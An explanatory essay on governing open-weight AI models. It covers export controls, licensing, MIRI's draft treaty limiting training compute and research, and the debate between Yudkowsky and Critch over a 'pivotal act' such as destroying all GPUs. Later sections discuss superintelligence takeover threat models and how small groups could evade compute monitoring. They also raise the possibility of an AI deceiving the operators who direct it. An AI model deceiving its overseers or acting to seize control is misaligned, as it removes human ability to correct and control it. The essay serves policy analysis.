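In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open models, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. For small groups, this principle favours controls that apply before a model is published. A government can license the sale of chips to a company that would train the next open model, or stop a laboratory from sending unpublished weights abroad. In both cases there is an identifiable seller and a buyer who doesn't yet have the chips or weights, which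 is no longer true once a model is on Hugging Face.

Export controls also concern only foreigners, so they don't cover an American who fine-tunes a model in Ohio, and better targeting can't close that gap. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would do little about misuse at home and would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model. A model released that way would no longer be open in the usual sense.

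### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The United States has several ways to restrict Chinese models but has so far used none of them broadly. It could make hosts liable or impose sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said are "on the table", Lawfare reports. Sanctions on a company like Moonshot could stop American cloud providers and other businesses from dealing with it, but they would not stop Moonshot from posting its next model on a Chinese site or an American from quietly downloading it.

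Congress may go further. Senate negotiators are drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and could challenge a blocking decision in federal court. The negotiators are Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. As of mid-September, they had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who would run the tests. The draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including SB 53.

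The bill's effect on small groups depends largely on how it defines its scope. It would cover models with "the most advanced capabilities", and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. If "most advanced" means the leading models at the time, an open model three months behind might never qualify, even if it could do everything that worried Congress about the leaders three months earlier. A fixed standard, such as whether a model can give substantial help with a biological weapon, would eventually cover open models as well. Cruz has said the talks concern catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, which would fit a fixed standard better.

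No American law can make a Chinese company keep its weights private. MacCarthy considers this the real gap in enforcement, and proposes that the United States negotiate with China and make safety tests a condition of access to the American market. The Chinese government has more control than any other government over what small groups will be able to download next year, since most of the best open models are Chinese.

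There are some signs that it may use that control. In July, Reuters reported that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to limit foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The export controls proposed on 16 October came with a warning about systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month by the Washington think tank CNAS, described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's policy. Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max is another possible sign, although it may have been purely commercial. Alibaba had also kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, mainly to sell cloud services, according to Tech Policy Press, but then published the weights of the equivalent Qwen 3.8 model.

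The October draft suggests that Beijing is supervising open releases more than retreating from them. According to AsiaOne, it would simplify licensing for open-source exports and exclude technology that is already public. *China won't stop its AI from going global* describes the licences for open releases as automatic. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers on the day the ministry published the draft. Beijing is therefore still allowing releases, but it has created a procedure that it could later use to refuse one.

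In an August analysis for Tech Policy Press, Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, doubts that fear of dissidents will change Beijing's mind, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely. He thinks a serious cyberattack, or a demonstration that a model can help to make a new pathogen, could persuade officials to act. They may also feel able to wait. Chinese models are some months behind American ones, so Beijing expects the Americans to run into any new danger first. Waiting is reasonable if the danger appears during those months, but if it appears only after criminals have had time to experiment with a downloaded model, the warning will come too late for that model.

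### The surveillance objection

None of these measures directly stops a person who has the weights and a suitable computer. In 2023, after Meta released Llama 2, people concerned with AI safety argued about whether fine-tuning it should require a government licence. Opponents said nobody could enforce this without universal surveillance. Llama 2's smallest version had 7 billion parameters, and anyone could fine-tune it offline on a home computer. To catch every unlicensed fine-tune, a government would have to monitor every powerful graphics card, including the millions used for games.

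A law can work even if, as the objection rightly says, it can't be completely enforced. Police find people who collect images of child abuse through websites, payments, informants and seized devices, without watching every computer, and the ban deters many others. Requiring a licence for fine-tuning would similarly help police catch people who sell or advertise models they have fine-tuned without one. But many people have legitimate reasons to fine-tune a model, whereas nobody has a legitimate reason to collect abuse images. If thousands of harmless hobbyists broke the law every week and police enforced it against only a few, officials would have a lot of discretion over whom to punish. The law might also face a constitutional challenge in the United States, where it is unclear whether weights count as speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

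Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, argued in June 2026 that a ban on companies hosting and using open models would still have a real effect, even if individuals kept their copies. This is persuasive as a claim about how much the models would be used, because most companies would obey the law and people at home would be left with the much weaker models that fit on their own machines.

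As Mollick argues, a ban could have a large effect without surveillance, but much of that effect would fall on the wrong people. A hospital would stop using an open model to summarise patient records, while someone writing fraudulent emails on a gaming computer would carry on. The ban would reduce danger mainly by making strong models harder to run and future releases less profitable. A government could get much of that benefit from rules on release and on hosting dangerous models, which would burden hospitals and start-ups less. Licensing private fine-tuning seems the worst option because it would require the most intrusion and give the government the least control.

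### What partial rules can achieve

Partial rules reduce both the number of groups that try something and each group's chance of success, and these two effects multiply. Suppose 1,000 small groups a year would attempt a dangerous project, each with a 1% chance of success. On average, ten would succeed each year. If takedowns and penalties deter 90% of the groups, and worse models and slower hardware halve the chances of the rest, the average falls to one success every two years. For fraud, harassment or ordinary hacking, a twentyfold reduction would be a huge improvement. Real policies are unlikely to do as well, but even a much smaller reduction could justify moderate burdens.

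The same numbers look worse if a single success is a catastrophe. With 100 groups left, each with a 0.5% chance of success per year, the probability of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. Over five years it is 92%, assuming that the attempts are independent and nothing else changes. Defenders might well lower the risk during those years by patching software, stockpiling vaccines and screening orders for dangerous materials. Partial rules are then worth roughly as much as the preparations people make while the rules hold.

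Rules on release can keep a dangerous capability away from nearly all small groups if every country with a capable developer adopts them in time. Once a model is published, rules on hosting, cloud computing and users can make it less common and harder to use well, but they cannot guarantee that nobody will use it. A government that needs that guarantee has to stop the model from being trained or published anywhere.

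## The case for a worldwide limit on training and research

Some people do want that guarantee, and propose to stop advanced AI development everywhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, argues that a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. In November 2025, MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted fifteen articles that would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. They think learning to do so could take decades.

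Their main concern is a superintelligence that nobody can control, which they don't expect humanity to survive. They do expect humanity to survive the misuse of AI by small groups such as criminals or terrorists, even if it leads to an unprecedented catastrophe. Since one uncontrollable superintelligence anywhere would be enough to cause extinction, they want limits in every country. They think a 10% chance of extinction would justify these limits, and that many experts put the risk at about that level.

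### The limits

The United States and China would lead the coalition, and as many other countries as possible would join. The two countries would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body would update the detailed rules and coordinate inspections, and either country could veto its decisions.

The rules for training depend on how much computation a run uses:

| Size of training run | Pretraining a new model | Post-training |
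|---|---|---|
| Under 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Banned |

A developer planning a monitored run would have to report it beforehand and give the technical body access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could pause the run if the model began to look dangerous, and could grant exceptions, for instance for medical systems or self-driving cars.

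These limits are low. Training the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and Kimi K2.5 probably took more, so nobody could legally repeat either run. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at around a million dollars. At that rate, monitoring would start with runs costing roughly $10,000, which a start-up or university department could afford. Inspectors from two governments seem unlikely to attend every such run, so in practice many projects might never get permission.

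MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but it proposes limiting computation because developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need, and MIRI admits that its proposed limit of 10^24 is a gamble. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake.

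People could keep using every model that existed when the agreement took effect, however large. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and they accept that nobody can stop people from running the ones with public weights. They hope instead to prevent major improvements to these models, so they set a lower limit for post-training.

The agreement would also cover hardware. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to register it and keep it in a monitored facility, though they would still own the chips and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to their destination. Governments would have 120 days to find all the existing clusters, although finding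 the smallest ones would probably take two years, according to the commentary.

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The earlier draft gives much more power to an international agency, whose fifteen-member council would decide most matters by majority vote. It would let a developer who heard nothing from the agency for 30 days go ahead with a monitored run, whereas the later draft always requires explicit approval. According to a note on the website, the 16-chip limit is twice what the book calls clearly safe. The later draft is probably easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, since no majority could outvote them, but other countries would have less say.

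### What a small group could still do

A group could legally own and use 16 H100s without telling anyone. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second (16 × 990 trillion × 0.4). Scher and colleagues instead assume that the group uses 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chips' peak speed, and reaches 50% of that peak. The table shows how long the group would need to reach each limit.

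| Limit | At 40% of 16-bit peak | On the MIRI researchers' assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins) | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban on all training) | 5 years | 2 years |

The group could therefore break the lower two limits fairly easily on unmonitored hardware. Reaching 10^24 would be much harder, since the group would have to keep the machines running for years without anyone noticing. Ten such groups together could reach 10^24 in six months, if slow connections between them didn't delay the work. The draft forbids pooling unmonitored chips in this way.

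Most small-scale work would stay well within the law. Monitoring would begin at 10^22 FLOP. The 20-minute fine-tune of an 8-billion-parameter model uses about 1/20,000 of that computation, and the 14-day heavy post-training run uses about 1/20. A group could also train a model with 32 billion active parameters on about 52 billion tokens before reaching the threshold. Pretraining the 8-billion-parameter model from scratch would need approval, but a small group could hardly afford it anyway.

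The student with a gaming computer might not notice the agreement. It also would not stop someone from removing a downloaded model's safeguards, and none of its fifteen articles deals with publishing weights. MIRI's plan mainly restricts the models that small groups could get in future, so governments worried about fraud, hacking or biological weapons would still need the partial rules on release, hosting and use.

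### Why the plan restricts research

A limit on computation alone would gradually stop working, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to cover clusters a third the size of the previous year's to provide the same protection. The 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single H100 in the third year and to a good gaming card in the fifth.

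Governments would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and call it "certainly not morally desirable" either way. They oppose monitoring gaming computers even though they would accept governments bombing data centres as a last resort. They propose restricting research instead, so that gaming computers never become dangerous enough to need monitoring.

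Progress can also come in sudden jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar advance in post-training could come with little warning. Researchers might also find a quite different approach that needs far less hardware.

The draft therefore covers four kinds of research:

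- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- ways to train outside monitored facilities, including methods that spread the work over many places
- better techniques for manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research, and governments would set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general capabilities.

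Hobbyists could therefore use existing methods freely but might not be allowed to invent better ones. Low-rank adapters, for example, make it possible to fine-tune a model on one graphics card. The version on the book's website restricts training methods optimised for "widely available or consumer hardware", so it would cover any new technique of this kind. It also restricts all research into forms of AI other than machine learning. The later draft is narrower, and a new kind of adapter might not be restricted unless officials decided that it dramatically reduced the computation needed for general-purpose AI. Under either version, hobbyists would have no clear way to tell in advance whether a new method was restricted, although the technical body would answer questions about where the boundary lies.

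### Keeping track of the researchers

Scher and colleagues think such a ban is enforceable because few people can do the work, probably thousands or tens of thousands. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only a few hundred may be critical. The largest AI conferences draw about 70,000 people.

American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and governments would track where they worked. Under the website's draft, their whereabouts would also be tracked. Auditors would work inside organisations whose projects were hard to distinguish from banned research. Informants could get legal protection and asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues would use incentives as well as penalties. They point to the centre that Western and other governments set up in the 1990s to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

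MIRI also argues that the expertise needed for frontier AI is hard to acquire, and that social pressure would discourage most experts from joining criminal groups. Governments could intervene in recruitment as they already do with terrorist organisations. The argument is plausible for people who have spent years at a leading laboratory and would have to give up a respectable career.

But these counts are more relevant to a secret government project than to a small group trying to make training cheaper. Someone could find a better way to train on a gaming card without ever having worked at a leading laboratory. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. They acknowledge that a few researchers could pursue a different approach on ordinary hardware, and that this would be harder to detect than a large project.

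In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the plan, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. He described the proposed methods as a "kitchen sink approach" and said that the small number of top researchers helps verification only while humans do most of the research. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories. If a group could run capable AI researchers on its own 16 chips, interviewing human experts would reveal much less.

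The ban could still slow progress a great deal without catching everyone. Most researchers want a salary, a publication record and colleagues, and would stop working on a topic if it meant losing all three. New methods also spread mainly because people publish them. A hobbyist who secretly found a better method could use it, but could no longer easily share it with thousands of others.

### Enforcement, and countries that refuse to join

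Governments would enforce the agreement against their own citizens, with penalties severe enough to deter violations. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries consider making it a crime against humanity to deliberately pursue superintelligence. The draft also presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to build a superintelligence. Taken literally, this would include a start-up that failed to report a $10,000 training run, although a sensible government would presumably treat that as an administrative offence.

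The process for countries would start with a request for an explanation, which a government would have to answer within five days. The council could then order more monitoring, make the country surrender its AI hardware or call for sanctions. Governments could also freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. If these measures failed, or in an emergency, a member could sabotage the project through a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force.

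The draft limits how governments could use force. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and why, keep harm to civilians as low as practical, and stop once the threat had ended. They could not use an attack to take territory or change a regime, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as evidence that governments sometimes carry out such attacks. These cases don't show that the target would accept an attack peacefully, especially if it had nuclear weapons and had never joined the agreement.

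Military force is also poorly suited to stopping small groups. An air force can hit a large data centre, but shutting down 16 chips in an office is a job for the local police. If the local government doesn't object to the project, the coalition would have to persuade it or send its own agents.

MIRI argues that the plan can succeed even if some countries stay out, because the coalition could deny them the hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them. If the United States, China and their allies all took part, outsiders could hardly build an advanced chip industry, and the chips they already had would wear out or become obsolete. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computers and help with their costs. Those that refused would face trade restrictions,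 and researchers who moved there to do banned work could face arrest.

These measures would be effective against a country that wants to train a frontier model, which takes thousands of chips, but much less effective against a small team looking for more efficient methods. The draft requires authorisation to export most other modern processors to non-members, but outsiders already have millions of computers. MIRI accepts that outsiders' research could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in hardware, though it thinks a country with few chips would need many years. It also concedes that a partial halt cannot remove the whole risk and would slow cautious countries while reckless ones carried on.

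### Whether governments would sign

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for a worldwide limit does not exist. Neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025, and the United States would have to give up its lead in AI. The researchers think this could change if leaders came to understand the danger, and MIRI adds that an alarming accident or public pressure might also prompt action.

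They don't expect governments to adopt the whole plan at once. The two countries might begin by promising not to use AI to attack power grids or banks, and by keeping track of the chips on their own territory. They could then tell each other about large training runs, and later test ways of checking limits on each other's data centres. The early steps require little of either government and could be useful even if nothing followed, so taking them would be weak evidence that either government would accept the later steps, which would shut down much of a very profitable industry.

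Earlier treaties offer some encouragement. In 1922 the naval powers agreed to limits below the size of their existing fleets, which meant scrapping dozens of large warships. Scher also mentions the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but notes that the market for them was about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion. Annual sales and a company's value are different measures, but AI is clearly a much larger industry. AI is also in private hands, unlike nuclear weapons, and its most useful systems are often the most dangerous.

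Scher's best argument that governments might agree is that a misaligned superintelligence would also destroy the country that built it. Countries cheat on nuclear treaties because nuclear weapons give their owners an advantage, but a government that expected to lose control of its own superintelligence would have no reason to cheat. If it expected the superintelligence to obey, however, it would have a stronger reason to cheat than any nuclear power ever had. Whether governments would agree therefore depends on whether leaders in both countries accept MIRI's view of the technical problem, which many AI researchers don't.

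Governments would also need to check on each other. The Oxford paper *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that they could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Small clusters are harder to check, and MIRI admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor its proposed 16-chip limit.

### Abuse of power

The plan would give governments new ways to control people. Governments would know where most AI chips were, have a say over who could train a model, and keep lists of researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They argue that the present course is worse, because an obedient superintelligence might give unrivalled power to whoever controlled it, possibly as few as one to ten people.

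This reply is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and its builders could control it. If it is far away, the halt would create a surveillance system now to protect against a distant danger. If nobody could control it, the danger is extinction rather than dictatorship, and the case for the halt has to rest on that. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility may reasonably accept considerable surveillance to avoid it, but should admit that the surveillance is a drawback.

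The council's structure offers some protection because neither the United States nor China could tighten the permanent rules alone, although the head of the technical body could change the thresholds for thirty days in an emergency. This protects the two governments from each other more than it protects their citizens. Nothing in the draft would stop both governments from using the research rules against a scientist they each found inconvenient, and researchers in Brazil or India would be subject to thresholds that only the United States and China could approve. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers and transparency as domestic safeguards, but leave the details to national law.

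The powers would at least apply mostly to companies and professional researchers. A person who fine-tunes a downloaded model would face less intrusion than if private fine-tuning required a licence.

### How the halt would end

The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse. Development could then resume in a single project under worldwide monitoring. Scher and colleagues don't explain how anyone would show that a method works on a system that doesn't exist yet.

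Critics who share many of MIRI's fears worry that the halt would slow the research needed to lift it. They would prefer to keep developing AI under international supervision, up to the most powerful systems people can still control, and use those systems for alignment research. They also doubt any agreement would last for decades. If it collapsed after ten years, the world might have better chips, less goodwill, and little progress on safety.

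Scher and colleagues answer that the first human-level systems may be unable to solve alignment quickly, and that more capable ones may be too dangerous to use. They call reliance on this approach "an irresponsible gamble". The two sides disagree about whether any AI systems can be capable enough to do the hard research but still safe enough to trust with it, and nobody has shown this either way. The draft could accommodate some of the critics' plan, because the technical body can authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations, but both governments would have to agree.

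Ending the halt early would be difficult. Either the United States or China could block any loosening of the rules, even if every other country wanted it. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and the others could still attack it if it tried to build a superintelligence. These terms are meant to stop a country from leaving to race ahead, but they might also discourage countries from joining. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions, so a determined country might ignore the conditions.

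### Open models released before the agreement

The agreement would leave existing models in use, so it works only if governments sign before anyone publishes a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. Scher and colleagues warn that once such a model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. For an open model, that would mean controlling every computer able to run it, possibly including the consumer machines that Scher and colleagues don't want monitored.

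In November 2025 MIRI thought existing models were not yet dangerous in this way but might be getting close. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. MIRI imagined the agreement would take effect in one to two years. More than a year later nobody has signed it, and open models have passed the closed models of that time, even in cybersecurity. An agreement signed today would leave all these open models in circulation, and anyone could improve them with up to 10^22 FLOP of post-training without asking permission.

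Delay also weakens the limits. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in November 2027 would achieve as much as a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek-R1 used, did when MIRI published the draft. The rate may be much faster. In December 2025, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computation needed to catch up with existing capabilities might fall by a factor of 60 a year. At that rate, a year's delay would mean lowering the ban's threshold from 10^24 to about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP to give the same protection. A group with 16 H100s could do a training run of that size in a month, so the ban would be far harder to enforce.

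Models can also become more capable without further training if users let them compute for longer on each problem. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could undermine rules based on training computation but would also make open-weight models less important. A group with the weights of a strong model gains less from them if good results take thousands of chips, and clusters of that size would be supervised under the agreement. That supervision would not help against a dangerous model that works well on one server.

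Signing late would still have some value, because it would outlaw training much stronger models for small groups to download and give defenders time to prepare for the models already in circulation. But if one of those models could already cause a catastrophe, or help a small group build something that could, MIRI's limits on training would come too late to prevent it.

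## The case for a pivotal act, and the case against it

Before MIRI proposed a treaty, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that restraint by governments and companies would only buy time, and that somebody would eventually have to use a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a catastrophic one. He calls such a large, decisive action a pivotal act. The word "pivotal" once covered anything that would save or destroy the world, but since late 2021 people have used it only for good actions, according to an editor's note quoted in the forum discussion *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*.

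### The argument in "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky made the case in June 2022 in an essay called "AGI Ruin". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an edited version last updated in May 2025, keeps the argument but mostly replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use". Points 4 to 7 of the essay contain five premises:

1. The chips that can train AI are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms.
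2. Actors with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power therefore become able to build an AI that could destroy the world.
3. If all the powerful actors hold back, this only delays the danger, unless progress in both chips and algorithms stops completely across the whole world.
4. Building a harmless AI doesn't help, because other people can still build a dangerous one. Something has to stop everyone.
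5. Nothing weak can stop everyone. An AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak for the job, and if people could do it without AI, they could do it now.

Yudkowsky concludes that whoever builds AGI first must use it for a pivotal act while few others have it. He guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He imagines a reckless rival, Facebook AI Research (Facebook is now Meta), destroying the world six months after a more careful developer succeeds. He adds that stopping that laboratory would not prevent "some eager open-source collaborative from destroying the world a year later". His argument therefore implies that an agreement among the leading companies would not be enough, even if they all kept it.

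### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors used for most AI training. An earlier version comes from his dialogue with the researcher Richard Ngo, quoted on the wiki page *Pivotal act*. In that version, an AI would build self-replicating microscopic machines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU, and do nothing else.

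Yudkowsky says he does not advocate using machines to hunt for chips all over the Earth. He calls the example a "mild overestimate" of how powerful an AI would have to be to stop everyone else in time. He says a real pivotal act should be somewhat easier, because such machines would be needlessly hard to align. He chose an example he could disown because he thinks every real candidate is too shocking for public debate.

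He mainly uses the example to test other people's proposals for aligning AI. He asks how each method would work on a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He thinks many proposals fail immediately, because the resulting AI either could not do anything on that scale or would not be easy to align.

This is a reasonable test, but Yudkowsky has not publicly endorsed any particular act, so nobody else can judge whether the easier act he has in mind would work or how many people it would hurt.

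### Why the AI would itself be dangerous

An AI that could carry out a pivotal act could also kill everyone if it had the wrong goals. To destroy the world's GPUs, it would have to invent new technology, use it in situations nobody had prepared the AI for, and overcome people who tried to stop it. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively keep it safe. The developers could not practise, because the world would notice the first failed attempt. He also thinks they could not check the AI's plan beforehand, since they would not understand all its effects.

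A weaker AI would be safer, but Yudkowsky argues that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning acts that an AI weak enough to be safe could perform and that would still stop everyone from building dangerous AI. He thinks a pivotal act is necessary, but he does not claim that anyone is likely to manage one. He would accept a powerful AI that carried one out with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks developers are not on course for even that.

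AI systems have become far more capable since 2022, but people at the leading companies still describe alignment as unsolved. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes one of them, who believes Anthropic is doing its best but adds that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks aligned AI systems could lower the risk without any single act having to be decisive. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he expects AI to become useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, and argues that checking an idea is usually much easier than having it. Aligned systems could then speed up safety research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and take up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would have used to grow.

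Much of this disagreement is about speed. A project that suddenly leaps far ahead of the rest may determine the outcome by what it does next, but no single project can stop the others if many advance together. The evidence so far favours Christiano, since the best open models are only about three months behind the best public closed ones. A short lead also leaves very little time for a pivotal act, because rivals would soon have similar systems with which to resist it.

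*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* proposes the term "AI defense system" instead. The term leaves open what form the defence would take, but keeps Yudkowsky's point that somebody must align an AI capable enough to be part of it.

### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, accepts more of Yudkowsky's argument than Christiano does. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after someone builds a safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he denies that the first developer should therefore shut down the others by force. Force here includes hacking into rivals' computers, destroying their hardware with tiny robots, running mass propaganda campaigns to get them closed, and threatening to do any of these.

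Critch's main objection is that intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm long before anyone can do it. A company with this plan would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. They would distrust other institutions, which would stop cooperating with the company or supporting it. They would also come to distrust each other, because as the company grew, new employees would express ordinary outside opinions and their colleagues would wonder who might abandon the plan. If the team built a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could shut the company down or defend themselves.

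The plan would also frighten competitors. Employees change jobs and talk, so other companies would learn that the company planning the act was willing to invade their property. They might fear for their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and hurt people. Each company would become more desperate to reach AGI first, keep some control over the future, and apply its own theory of safety. Carrying out the act would also be dangerous, because the AI might be deceiving the people who ordered it to attack.

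A simple model in the forum post *Claim* helps show why companies might race. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to rush. Rushing may cause a catastrophe, and each developer would rather build the first friendly AI than let the other do so. The initial assumption is that the winner immediately takes control of all other AI development, so the world runs the risk only once.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and a developer values a catastrophe at −1, its rival's success at 0.6 and its own success at 1. If the rival is already rushing, staying out is worth 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.28. Joining, with an even chance of winning, is worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.44, so the developer joins. Now suppose the winner would leave the loser alone, and each developer who rushes adds a separate 20% risk. The chance that both avoid catastrophe is 64%, so joining is worth 0.64 × 0.8 − 0.36,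 or about 0.15, and the developer does better to stay out, which is still worth 0.28.

With these numbers, the expectation of a pivotal act causes a race, but the total risk is 20% either way. The race increases the risk only if developers in a hurry take less care, as Critch expects. Some readers of Critch's essay doubted that the intention to carry out a pivotal act matters much, because companies already have many other reasons to race.

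### A pivotal process

Critch also thinks the argument for a pivotal act leaves out other ways an AI company could use what it knows. A company will probably develop surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. It can show them to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible, and those outsiders can help design and enforce regulation. Critch wants humanity to be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, for instance with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices, but thinks AI companies should not be the ones planning to build them.

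Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, develops this into an alternative called a pivotal process, in which many institutions each make part of the change. Critch's example is an "AI immune system", made up of a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that would disable any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. Building it would be a pivotal act if one company imposed the whole system, but a pivotal process if companies designed the parts and governments installed them on their own territory. Critch does not predict that a process will succeed, but expects it to be safer than an act, because the world would change piece by piece, and easier, because nobody would have to staff a laboratory with people who think like villains.

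Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking how the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, and what it would do to countries that refused. He argued that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. This is a good objection to the immune system, which would have to watch the student's gaming computer as well as the data centres. The objection applies equally to a pivotal act that Yudkowsky won't name.

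Another commenter, who had worked on secure hardware and software, doubted that anyone could say what evidence of a rogue AI would look like. The consequences could be serious if an American system mistakenly destroyed equipment in China.

Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, wanted people to consider both pivotal acts and processes. He worried that extra steps and participants would hide a plan's flaws and slow the most careful developers while careless ones caught up. Preventing a project from doing harm also doesn't necessarily make the world safer. When American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented harm from bad tests, but Bensinger thinks the lack of testing did much more harm.

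John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, challenged Critch's hope that demonstrations would persuade governments. Wentworth's counterexample was gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Governments have not banned it, despite frightening demonstrations and plenty of ideas for regulating it. Wentworth asked why they would do better with AI, where the danger is harder to see and there is far more money to be made. Wentworth also complained that Critch had listed the drawbacks of planning a pivotal act without comparing its chances of success with those of a joint effort. Even allowing for other people's reactions, Wentworth thought a single actor was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed.

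About a year later, Wentworth conceded that he had been somewhat too pessimistic, since governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI work. Events in 2026 support Critch further. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that these employees asked Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI down. The signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to pace development with the White House. People who work on the technology are asking governments to act, much as Critch hoped, but a request for a plan falls far short of a worldwide halt.

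The writer Scott Alexander suggested as a compromise that nobody should found a company to perform a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning developer who happens to be able to perform one should do it, because others are probably close behind. This avoids recruiting a team to carry out sabotage. It may not reassure rivals, who would know that any successful developer was expected to shut them down.

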